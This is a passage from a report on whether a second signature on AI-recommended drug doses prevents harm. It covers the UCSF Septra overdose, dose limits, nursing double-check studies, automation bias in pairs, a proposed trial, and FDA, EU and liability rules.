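| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 24% | 1.0 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 31% | 1.3 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 4.0 |

High dependence gives the same 2.4 as a correlation of 0.5 because, when both people have the same miss rate, the THERP equations are the correlation formula with ρ fixed at 0, 0.05, about 0.14, 0.5 or 1. An analyst chooses the level by judging how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. Two clinicians who sign for the same dose on the same screen within a minute of each other would probably belong near the bottom of the table.

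The levels look more exact than they are. According to Yang and Park, the values have no documented basis, and the handbook advised revising them once data became available. Engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the values from students starting up a simulated reactor. In their eight example pairs of actions, dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate comes from only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 runs. All eight pairs had failed together at least once, so the examples may exaggerate dependence. The same student also performed both actions, which is quite different from having a colleague check the work.

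They also found that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the display, which would be worth testing in hospitals. If the same were true of dosing, a pharmacist working from the laboratory system would be a more useful second check than a colleague looking at the physician's screen.

In a newer method from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation for the next person, then recalculates that person's chance of error, rather than starting from a fixed level of dependence between the two errors. This suits hospitals because a wrong dose often looks more official at each step.

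### How 38½ tablets got past several people

In 2013, UCSF gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 antibiotic tablets at once when the correct dose was one (UCSF, *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care*, 2015). The error didn't involve AI; the hospital's ordering software multiplied a number by a weight and applied a default unit. The case is still useful because the people who handled the dose took many of the steps that hospitals hope will catch a bad AI recommendation.

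The details come from Wachter's account, as reprinted by Isegoria. The boy was in hospital for a colonoscopy and routinely took the antibiotic, Septra, to prevent infections. He weighed 38.6 kg. A resident ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 mg, but the standard tablet contains 160 mg. Hospital policy barred the pharmacist from approving an order that differed from the tablet by more than 5%, so he texted the resident to ask her to order 160 mg instead.

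She reopened the order, typed "160" and clicked to accept. For children under 40 kg, however, the screen defaulted to milligrams per kilogram, so she had ordered 160 mg for each of his 38.6 kilograms, or 6,176 mg. The pharmacist's first review had worked as intended and found a discrepancy of 33 mg. That discrepancy mattered little, but correcting it led to an overdose of about 6,000 mg.

The software warned about the new dose, but PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) reports that colleagues had advised the resident to "just ignore the alerts". The number of alerts makes this advice easier to understand. O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, another chapter of Wachter's book, mentions that even ordering Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child triggered one. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* quotes Wachter's figures of 30,000 alerts a month for doctors and 160,000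 for pharmacists at UCSF.

The corrected order went back for approval. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* reports that the software flagged the dose each time and a person decided to keep it. The pharmacist had just asked for 160, and the new order contained the number 160. This was probably a clear case of a primed check, because he already knew what number to expect and the one on the screen seemed to match.

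A robot then packed the tablets exactly as ordered. Pharmacists had once checked this step, but the pharmacist explains in a passage quoted on the blog Rough Type that the hospital had dropped the check because the robot was so expensive and so accurate.

The nurse was the first person with any reason to look at the tablets themselves, not just their number. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), she thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode, which confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets. Salber adds that the nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward, and that the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

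The barcode scan falsely reassured the nurse because it compared the packet with the order, and both contained the same mistake. The nurse could have made an independent check at the bedside by asking the boy or his mother how many Septra tablets he usually took at home. Hours after taking the dose, he had a seizure and stopped breathing, though he survived. A senior resident noticed the dose only when he came to examine the boy for numbness and confusion, six hours after the nurse had given it.

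A resident, a pharmacist and a nurse had all accepted the dose, but their decisions were far from independent. The pharmacist had supplied the number that the resident typed, and the nurse received sealed packets from a system that had already approved them. If each had independently missed 20% of such errors, fewer than one in a hundred would have got past all three. The case can't show how often such checks fail, because people write books about the rare dose that gets past everyone rather than the many that somebody stops.

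### Automatic dose limits

Software could have stopped the Septra order more reliably than another signature. Even a generous limit of five tablets per dose would have been enough if nobody could override it. A limit that blocks the order is called a hard stop, while a soft limit shows a warning that the prescriber can dismiss.

*Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, argues for hard stops. It describes an overdose of amphotericin B, an antifungal drug that comes in a conventional and a lipid-based form. The software prompted the prescriber to verify that the dose was no more than 1.5 mg per kilogram, but the prompt disappeared when the prescriber pressed Enter. The pharmacist thought the order was for the lipid-based form and obtained the required approval from an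 infectious disease specialist. The pharmacy then prepared the conventional form, and the nurse did not notice. The specialist did give a second opinion, but on a different product from the one the patient received.

Hard stops can also block treatment that a patient needs. Penn Medicine reports a trial of a nearly hard stop for prescriptions that combined the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. After 57.2% of the alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received one of the drugs late, though none came to harm. The trial tested an alert for a drug interaction, but a dose limit set too low would cause the same kind of delay.

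In the example of 1,000 doses, suppose a hard stop blocks 10 of the 20 dangerous ones. If people miss the remaining 10 at the same rate as the original 20, every figure in the earlier table halves. One careful checker lets through 2 dangerous doses, two careful checkers with a correlation of 0.5 let through 1.2, and two relaxed checkers let through 2.8.

This is probably too optimistic, because a limit blocks extreme doses, which people are good at catching. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 4 dangerous doses come from a false weight and 16 are easier to catch. If the limit blocks 10 of the easier doses, a careful checker still misses 80% of the 4 and 5% of the remaining 6, so an average of 3.5 get through instead of 4. The limit blocks half of the dangerous doses but only an eighth of those that would have reached patients. It helps more if the checker has become careless. If she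 misses 30% of the easier doses instead of 5%, 8 dangerous doses get through without the limit and 5 with it.

A limit per kilogram also uses the weight in the record. Suppose the ward's software blocks insulin doses above 0.6 units per kilogram per day. For the man who weighs 80 kg, 50 units is 0.625 units per kilogram and should be blocked. The software divides by the recorded weight of 100 kg, gets 0.5 and lets the dose through. To catch the error, it would need a separate rule that compares the new weight with earlier ones. It would also need a lower limit, since too little heparin or insulin can also harm a patient.

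### Checking every dose or only some

A hospital with few spare staff could require a second review of only some doses. Suppose it selects 100 of the 1,000, and these include 12 of the 20 dangerous ones. One careful person checks all 1,000, and a second person independently recalculates the selected 100. About 2.1 dangerous doses get through, 0.5 from the selected group and 1.6 from the rest. That is slightly better than the 2.4 that get through when two careful people check every dose with a correlation of 0.5, and the second person reviews only a tenth as many doses. Independently recalculating all 1,000 would reduce the number to 0.8, if staff could keep it up.

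The result depends on how well the hospital chooses which doses get a second check. In this example, the selected group must contain at least 10 of the dangerous doses to match the universal check with a correlation of 0.5. If it contains only 5, 3.2 dangerous doses get through. The first checker must also stay careful with the other 900 doses. She may assume that a dose nobody selected is safe, much as Jabbour's clinicians may have found a missing AI score reassuring. If she then misses 40% of the dangerous doses among those 900, the total rises to 3.7.

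Selecting by drug is the simplest method. Hospitals already keep lists of high-alert drugs, such as insulin and heparin, for which mistakes are especially likely to cause harm. But Septra is an ordinary antibiotic, and Wachter describes the boy's prescription as probably the simplest the resident would write that day. A rule that selected unusual doses, such as those more than twice the normal amount or well above what the patient took the day before, would have caught it.

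Either method could miss a 50-unit dose for a man recorded as 100 kg, unless the ward reviewed all its insulin doses. Selecting the doses the software is least certain about can also miss a wrongly recorded weight, but it may pick out patients unlike those the software was developed on, whom the other rules might miss. Using all three rules would catch more errors but also select more doses, and staff who review hundreds of correct orders may stop looking closely at them. PSNet similarly recommends that only the most serious computer alerts interrupt the clinician.

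Evidence from practice is hard to interpret. Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026), in *Medical error in neonatal units*, surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborns. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five medication errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug. The checks may not explain this difference, because 71% of the units that checked only high-alert drugs reported that many errors, compared with 38% of those that checked nothing, and it is hard to see how checking some drugs could be worse than checking none.

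The units may instead have differed in how many errors they noticed and reported. Units with electronic reporting systems and units in northern Italy also recorded more errors, and the analysis did not adjust for these differences. In their abstract, Massenzi and colleagues associate selective checking with higher error rates, but in their discussion they describe it as better at detecting errors. They also quote ISMP's advice to use independent double checks selectively, so that the checks don't become a ritual.

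A hospital that reviews only some doses can check whether its rules select the right ones by also reviewing a random sample of the rest, but this is slow. If 8 dangerous doses remain among the 900 that the rules did not select from a batch of 1,000, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them less than half the time. Even if the reviewer recognised every dangerous dose, the hospital would need about ten such batches to find four.

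## What second checks have achieved in practice

Most of the measured results on second checks come from nursing, because nurses have checked one another's drug doses for decades. A nurse checking a colleague's syringe mainly asks whether it holds what the prescriber ordered, while a second signer on a dose proposed by software would have to judge whether the order itself is right. The nursing studies are still the best guide to how people behave when a rule requires two of them to check.

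### Double checks on children's wards

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how each double check went. A reviewer who knew nothing about the checks then compared each dose with the patient's chart to find errors.

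Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses were not supposed to share details that might influence the second person. They nearly always did the check, but almost never independently.

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Westbrook and colleagues found 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses completed a double check and 71 per 100 when they did not. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The study therefore found no benefit from primed checks, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit. The researchers couldn't assess independent checks because there were only 36, too few to analyse.

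The error rates are high because any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error. More importantly for AI dosing, the reviewer compared each dose with the order. If a physician had signed an order for 50 units of insulin for a man who needed 40, and the nurse had given 50, the reviewer would have found no dose error.

#### Checks that nurses chose to make

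Under the policy, nurses could decide whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they checked 416 of them. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 0.71 times as high with a check (0.54 to 0.95). Dose errors accounted for most of the difference, at 17.3 per 100 doses with a check and 29.0 without.

The checks may not have caused this difference, because nurses chose which doses to check. They were more likely to do so after 6 pm and when they weren't doing two tasks at once. A nurse with a quiet evening has time to find a colleague and also to measure the dose carefully, so she would probably make fewer errors even if the colleague barely looked. The analysis adjusted for the differences that observers recorded, but they didn't measure how careful each nurse was. The bias could also run the other way if nurses ask for help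 mainly with doses they doubt, which would make voluntary checks look less useful than they are. To find out how much the checks themselves reduce errors, researchers would have to decide at random which of the requested checks went ahead.

Only 7 of the 416 voluntary checks were independent, so the second nurse usually knew what to expect. If the voluntary checks still prevented errors, perhaps it was because someone who asks for a check wants an answer.

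Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time spent looking for her. In the previous section's example with a correlation of 0.5, a second person stopped 1.6 more dangerous doses in every 1,000. At the nurses' pace, stopping each of those doses would take about 67 hours of work. A physician checking a number on a screen should need much less time than a nurse watching a colleague prepare an infusion, but the same calculation applies.

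### Trials of double checking

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and rated three as good. One linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant effect, and one measured only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to tell whether double checks work.

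In one of the weaker trials in their review, nurses in five hospital units gave 5,238 insulin injections to 266 patients, and only some units required double checks. The odds of an error were 28% lower with double checks, but after the analysis accounted for repeated injections by the same nurse, the reduction was 15% and no longer statistically significant. The trial also used different methods to count errors in the two groups. Nurses who double-checked reported errors anonymously, while researchers searched patients' records for errors in the other group, which probably turns up more of them.

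An older trial on wards for elderly patients covered 129,234 doses and found 2.12 errors per 1,000 with double checks and 2.98 without. The observers in Sydney found more than 200 times as many errors per 1,000. Differences in definition explain part of that gap, but the older trial also relied partly on staff reports, which miss errors that nobody noticed.

#### Planted errors in a simulation

Researchers who plant errors in a simulation know how many there are to find. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated patient. Twenty-two pairs gave midazolam, a sedative that hospital policy allowed one nurse to check, and the other 21 gave insulin, which required two nurses to check. Both scenarios contained a wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's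 weight.

| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |

Every double-checking pair caught the wrong drug, but two-thirds missed the wrong dose of insulin. A nurse only has to compare the label with the order to catch a wrong drug, but she has to doubt the order and do a calculation to catch a dose that is wrong for the patient's weight. Checking the dose this way is much closer to what the second signer of an AI dose would have to do.

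The effect of the double check is less certain. Seven pairs caught the wrong dose with a double check and two with a single check, a difference that could be due to chance. The drugs also differed, and nurses may be warier of insulin whatever the policy requires. Independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones, though the nurses had not been assigned to either kind. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured or hurried a colleague who had doubts.

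#### Enforcing independence

In a 2026 trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through two-hour simulations with 640 chances to detect an error. Each pair used single checks for some sets of medicines and independent double checks for others. Johanna Westbrook, who led this trial and the Sydney study, discusses the trial in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an opinion article that argues for ending mandatory double checks.

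| Nurses | Errors caught with single checks | Errors caught with independent double checks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Independent checks helped overall, but all of the benefit came from experienced nurses. The apparent decline among the less experienced could be chance.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much two people's mistakes overlap. Nurses missed 33.7% of errors when they checked alone. If two nurses missed errors independently, both would miss about 11%, but the pairs missed 22.3%. The formula from the previous section then gives a correlation of about 0.49, assuming that each nurse was as careful in a pair as alone.

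Many of the first checkers were less careful than when they checked alone, so the true correlation was probably lower. Psychologists call the tendency to put less effort into a shared task social loafing. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Since they caught 73% alone, they would have caught about 58% as first checkers. The pair caught 67%, so the second nurse found only about a fifth of the errors the first had missed.

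Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure seems to describe the first checker's own performance, because the pairs as a whole caught more errors. Her case is strongest against the primed checks that wards use. Independent checks by experienced nurses did well in the simulation, but participants overwhelmingly said such checks were not feasible on a busy ward. Independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

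#### Removing the rule

One paediatric intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks of high-risk drugs. Konwinski, Steenland and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, reviewed 37,968 doses given to 4,417 patients over 40 months. According to Westbrook, errors, deaths and time in hospital did not increase. This is reassuring about dropping the checks as that unit had carried them out, but the study again counted only errors that staff had reported. Deaths and length of stay depend on so many other things that a few extra wrong doses would probably not change them noticeably.

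### What a completed check contains

You can't tell from two signatures on a record what either person looked at. The geriatric department of Lausanne University Hospital requires an independent double check for every opioid dose. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) asked 86 pairs of its staff, including nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians, to prepare morphine and give it to a mannequin in a room with planted errors. Assessors looked for seven actions in the double check, such as confirming the patient's identity and going back to the original prescription.

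The median pair did one of the seven checks. Pairs most often checked the dose (48%), followed by the drug (30%), the patient's identity (24%), the time (12%) and the route (9%). These checks were poorly matched to the mistakes the pairs were making. In 95% of pairs, the person preparing the morphine had already drawn up the right amount, but 40% of pairs never noticed that the name on the patient's wristband differed from the name in the record.

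The morphine prescription shows how a checker can approve a wrong dose. It was for 0.3 ml of an oral solution containing 10 mg per ml, or 3 mg. The cupboard held only a weaker oral solution, with 1 mg per ml, and a 10 mg per ml solution for injection. If a nurse had drawn up 0.3 ml of the weaker solution, the patient would have received a tenth of the intended dose, and a colleague who compared the syringe with the "0.3 ml" on the screen would have confirmed it. Only 55% of pairs noticed that the solution was wrong.

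This was a training exercise, and assessors may have missed a silent glance at a label. But the participants knew that assessors were watching and that the exercise was about safe administration, which should have made them more thorough than usual.

A check can fail even when it covers the right item. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, all of which reached the patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step containing the error but did not recognise that it was wrong. The medical students in the prescribing experiment did much the same.

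ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, explains that double checks work best against slips that arise in one person's mind, because a colleague is unlikely to make the same slip. If the error comes from the task or the display, such as a badly printed decimal point, both people will probably make it. A wrong patient weight in the record misleads both signers in the same way.

More specific instructions can help checkers find errors. In a simulation of chemotherapy checks, adding an explicit patient identity check raised detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points. For AI doses, an equivalent step might be "compare today's weight with the last one recorded". It would be much harder to follow an instruction to "check that the dose is appropriate", or to confirm afterwards that someone had done so.

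### Why people skip the second check

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double checks and what makes them comply. The reasons for skipping them are mostly practical. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% named workload and staff shortages, and 65% said there was sometimes no second nurse. Nurses also judge the risk themselves, and are less likely to ask for a check on a drug they know well. Junior nurses hesitate to ask senior ones for fear of annoying them.

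The dose calculation seems to be especially easy to skip. Observers at a British children's hospital found that nurses complied with at least 90% of the required checks at 11 of 15 steps, but with only 30% at the dose calculation. Recalculating takes more effort than reading a label, and a second signature on an AI dose would depend on this step more than any other.

Four of the studies tried to improve compliance.

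| Setting | What changed | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin in two American rehabilitation units | Training, posters and co-signature stickers | 35% | 72% |
| Infusion pumps in an American children's hospital | Reminders, weekly feedback and a check built into the pause before a procedure | 0% | 90% |
| High-alert drugs in a Chinese hospital | A standard procedure, barcodes and audits | Not reported | 100% |
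| Dose calculations in a Malaysian neonatal unit | Lectures, posters and a written procedure | 79.3% | 4.7% |

In Malaysia, compliance fell sharply after the training, which the researchers attributed mainly to the lack of a free colleague and nurses' reluctance to interrupt one another. The American children's hospital added the check to an existing pause in the team's work, and staff caught four pump-programming errors without meaningful delays.

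The other two results are less impressive than they look, because the rehabilitation units counted signed stickers and the Chinese hospital relied on inspections and nursing records. The Sydney hospital would also have looked excellent by that standard, since more than nine in ten of its required checks took place. A hospital that introduces dual sign-off for AI doses can expect nearly every dose to have two signatures, particularly if the software won't release the order without them, but it will learn almost nothing from those signatures about the quality of the checks.

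Electronic systems could make independent checks easier. Zhao and colleagues suggest having each nurse enter her own calculation and letting the software flag any difference. But extra steps also discourage checking. In Sydney, the odds of completing a required double check were 28% lower with electronic charts than with paper ones, perhaps because both nurses had to log in.

### Pharmacists and physicians as second checkers

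Pharmacist review is the existing hospital practice closest to a second signature on a prescribed dose. Unlike a nurse giving an injection, the pharmacist can question the order itself. Semple and Roughead (2009), in *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, concluded that published studies supported clinical pharmacists' role in making medication use safer.

Their review also describes an audit at a Brisbane hospital, where computer-generated discharge prescriptions contained 25 dosing errors among 700 medicines and handwritten ones contained 5 among 605. The system dates from 2001 and offered no dosing advice, but the audit shows that neatly printed prescriptions can contain more wrong doses than handwritten ones, which leaves pharmacists more errors to catch.

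Pharmacists find many errors. In the EQUIP study, which Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues carried out for Britain's General Medical Council in 2009, pharmacists at 19 hospitals reviewed 124,260 prescribed items and recorded about 9 errors per 100. That rate doesn't show how many errors they missed.

Better evidence that pharmacists prevent harm comes from a 1999 study by Leape, Cullen and colleagues, *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit*. After a pharmacist joined one unit's morning rounds, preventable harm from prescribing errors fell there from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days, but it did not fall in a comparison unit. Physicians accepted nearly all of the pharmacist's suggestions.

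That pharmacist was present while the team was choosing the drugs, so she could hear about the patient and object before anyone had committed to a dose. The results therefore support involving pharmacists in the decision more strongly than they support sending them a finished order to approve. The study compared only two units in one hospital, so other changes could have contributed.

A randomised trial in six French emergency departments tested checks between physicians, though not specifically on doses. Doctors briefly presented their patients to a colleague, who gave feedback. Serious medical errors affected 6.4% of 840 patients during periods with these checks and 10.7% of 840 during periods without them. The reduction was statistically significant for near misses but not for preventable harm.

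These were primed checks, since the colleague heard the first doctor's account before giving an opinion, but they still seem to have worked. Presenting a case aloud forces a doctor to put its details in order, and a colleague who has set time aside can ask a question that the first doctor hadn't considered. A second signature might therefore achieve more if the rule required a short conversation about the patient instead of just a request in a corridor to sign for 50 units. The colleague would still depend on what the first doctor chose to mention.

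### Two people supervising one machine

When an AI recommends a wrong dose, both the clinician and the person checking it may trust the software that made the error. Aviation researchers have studied this situation for longer than medical researchers have. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. An automated aid alerted them to most important events, but it sometimes missed one or gave an instruction that other instruments contradicted. Crews were as likely as people working alone to overlook the missed events and to follow the wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they overlooked missed events.

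The participants were students, who might have lacked a professional crew's habits. A year later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the work with airline pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. The crews still showed automation bias, and neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation made a detectable difference. Like the pilots in the previous section, some crews falsely remembered an engine fire, so having a second person in the cockpit did not prevent this error either.

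In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less than people who were solely responsible for it. According to the paper's subtitle, four eyes don't see more than two "if everyone turns a blind eye". The less experienced nurses in the 2026 trial also checked less when they were first checkers, although no automation was involved.

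More recent experiments have used AI advice, though none concerned drug doses. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used an AI's help to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation. If clinicians behave the same way, a team that discusses an AI-recommended dose on a ward round could be more likely to accept it than a physician alone.

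*Does More Advice Help?*, by Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), found the opposite effect when people always saw a second opinion alongside the AI's advice: they followed wrong AI advice less often, but they also rejected more good advice. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask a person for an opinion, they sometimes relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more good advice. This resembles the Sydney result for voluntary checks. It also supports making it easy for physicians to ask for help, as it was for the doctors in Festor's simulation, although a physician who sees nothing wrong with a dose won't ask.

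### How far these results apply to AI doses

The behaviour seen in these studies probably applies to AI dose checks better than the exact figures do. Nurses, pilots and students all tended to do less when someone else shared the task, for reasons that weren't specific to their jobs. Physicians and pharmacists who both sign for AI doses will probably do the same. A rule requiring independent checks is also likely to produce mostly primed ones, since only 1% of checks in Sydney were independent despite a detailed policy.

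The nurses' detection rates don't apply to second checks of AI doses, because the nurses had an order to compare the syringe with. A second physician who reviews an AI dose often has no such standard, so she might catch fewer errors than the nurses did. A pharmacist who has the morning's kidney test result might catch more, because she has information that the first signer lacked.

A second physician can also compromise on a dose, which none of these studies measured, whereas a nurse's check ends with a match or a mismatch. Suppose the physician would have chosen 40 units for a patient, but sees that the software recommended 50 and her colleague signed for 48. She may accept 48 as close enough, or suggest 45. Her colleague's dose has already moved toward the software's, so the AI influences her twice, once directly and once through him. Counting only how often she approves or rejects the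 order would miss this influence.

### A trial of the second signature

A direct test would have physicians sign for AI doses for simulated patients, because researchers can't plant dangerous doses on a real ward. It would need to separate the errors the second person catches from those the first person stops catching because someone else is checking. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign physicians to four conditions.

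| Condition | What the first physician is told | What the second person does |
|---|---|---|
| Single signature | Nobody else will check | There is no second person |
| Expected check | A colleague will check | Nothing, as the researchers record the dose before any check |
| Countersignature | A colleague will check | Sees the AI's dose and the signed dose, then approves or changes it |
| Independent dose | A colleague will check | Chooses a dose from the patient's data before seeing either |

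If physicians signed more wrong doses when they expected a second check than when they signed alone, the difference would measure how much less careful the expected check made them. Comparing the countersignature with the independent dose would show how much priming weakens the second check. The researchers would have to record exact doses at every stage to detect partial movement toward the AI's dose as well as outright acceptance.

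Some of the planted errors should be extreme and others plausible, such as 50 units for a man who needs 40. A few should come from false data that the second person could discover only by looking outside the record. If all the errors were extreme, the trial would mostly test whether two people can spot an absurd number, which an automatic dose limit does with less effort.

Such a trial would be large. Suppose one physician misses 20% of dangerous doses and a pair misses 12%, as in the previous section's example with a correlation of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 325 dangerous doses in each condition, and more because several doses would come from the same physician. If 2% of the doses were dangerous, each condition would need more than 16,000 doses. If 10% were dangerous, each would need about 3,250, but participants would soon learn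 to expect errors, as Festor's doctors probably did when a third of the advice was unsafe.

The trial should also count sound doses that the second person blocks or changes for the worse. If the trial showed a clear benefit, researchers could then randomly assign real wards to one signature or two and measure how often the second person changed a dose, what happened to patients' glucose or drug levels, and how long each dose was delayed. Insulin given an hour late because nobody was free to sign for it can also harm a patient.

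## What the law requires of the person who signs

Neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor the European Union's AI Act requires a second signature on a dose that software recommends, though a hospital may require one. The American and European rules mostly concern how companies design the software and how hospitals use it. Whether a physician was wrong to sign for 50 units is mainly a question of negligence law, which varies by country and by American state.

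### The American guidance

American law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, so companies can sell it without the FDA's permission. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. FDA lists this guidance as final, but it isn't binding. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as continuous glucose readings.
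- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
- It gives a clinician recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition therefore applies only to software that claims the exemption. If a physician can't follow a program's reasoning, the program counts as a device, and the company can still sell it with the FDA's authorisation. The condition also doesn't require the physician to review anything, so she can sign without opening the explanation.

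The FDA recommends that software meet this condition by identifying its inputs, describing in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and pointing out missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data. Unexpected data could include a recorded weight that differs sharply from an earlier one.

The guidance warns that automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission, and that it increases when a decision is urgent because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth condition, and a program that recommends noradrenaline rates for a patient in septic shock would almost certainly be a device. Having time to check does not guarantee that a clinician will avoid these errors, as the students in the prescribing experiment showed.

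The guidance is less clear about software that gives a single, exact dose. Software that gives a specific treatment directive fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance's examples of exempt software include a program that suggests several options for intravenous fluid from a daily blood test, and its examples of devices include an insulin calculator for patients and software that plans radiotherapy from scans. None of the examples is a program that gives a hospital physician one exact drug dose based on the patient's record. Because several doses are often reasonable, the maker of such a program might struggle to argue that only one option was appropriate. A maker that wanted the exemption would have a reason to show a range of doses instead.

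### The European rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, which is probably true of most dosing software.

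These duties don't apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them by a year for AI in regulated products.

Article 14's two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list of suspects. Two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A hospital can adopt a similar dual sign-off for AI doses, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

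European data protection law may matter sooner. As Holm and colleagues explain, it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and official guidance applies this to decisions about access to health services. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which means the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If a physician confirms every dose without checking it, a patient could argue that the software alone made the decision.

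### Who is responsible for a harmful dose

Traditional legal doctrine places responsibility on the clinician, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the ethical and legal literature. To prove negligence, the patient generally has to show that she failed to take the care expected of someone in her position and that this caused the harm, so a wrong dose alone isn't enough. If the physician could see that the man weighed far less than 100 kg, he would have a fairly strong case against her. His case would be weaker if nothing available to her suggested that the weight was wrong.

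In England, Holm and colleagues note, the patient could also sue the hospital trust, either as the doctor's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care, and might also sue the software's developer. A claim against the developer would be difficult here because the software calculated correctly from the weight it received. Holm and colleagues count bad input as the system's error only if the system should have detected it. The patient has a different problem when the fault lies inside a complex model, because even its designers may be unable to explain how it reached the dose.

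Holm and colleagues use an imaginary junior doctor to show why blaming the signer can be unfair. She works in a busy emergency department that tells her to use an AI system, which she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a plausible diagnosis a 76% probability, and she starts treatment for it, but the diagnosis is wrong. She could be legally negligent if a specialist would have decided correctly, even though her employer gave her little time and told her to trust the system. Overruling the system may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone.

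They argue for no-fault compensation, which New Zealand has had in some form since 1974. A patient there receives payment for an injury that isn't a necessary or ordinary result of treatment, without having to prove who was at fault. The man with the insulin overdose wouldn't need to establish whether the physician, the colleague who guessed his weight or the developer was to blame. The main objections are that such schemes cost more, because more patients qualify, and that clinicians and hospitals may take less care if they face no lawsuits.

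#### What a second signature adds

There seems to be no published court ruling on an AI dose with two signatures, so the effect of the second signature has to be inferred from general legal principles. It usually makes a second person responsible without relieving the first. Each signer owes the patient reasonable care, and a court would ask what each should have noticed from the information they had. Suppose a pharmacist also approved the 50 units. The physician could see the patient, while the pharmacist had only the recorded weight, so a court could find only the physician negligent. If it found both negligent, it could divide the compensation between them or their employers.

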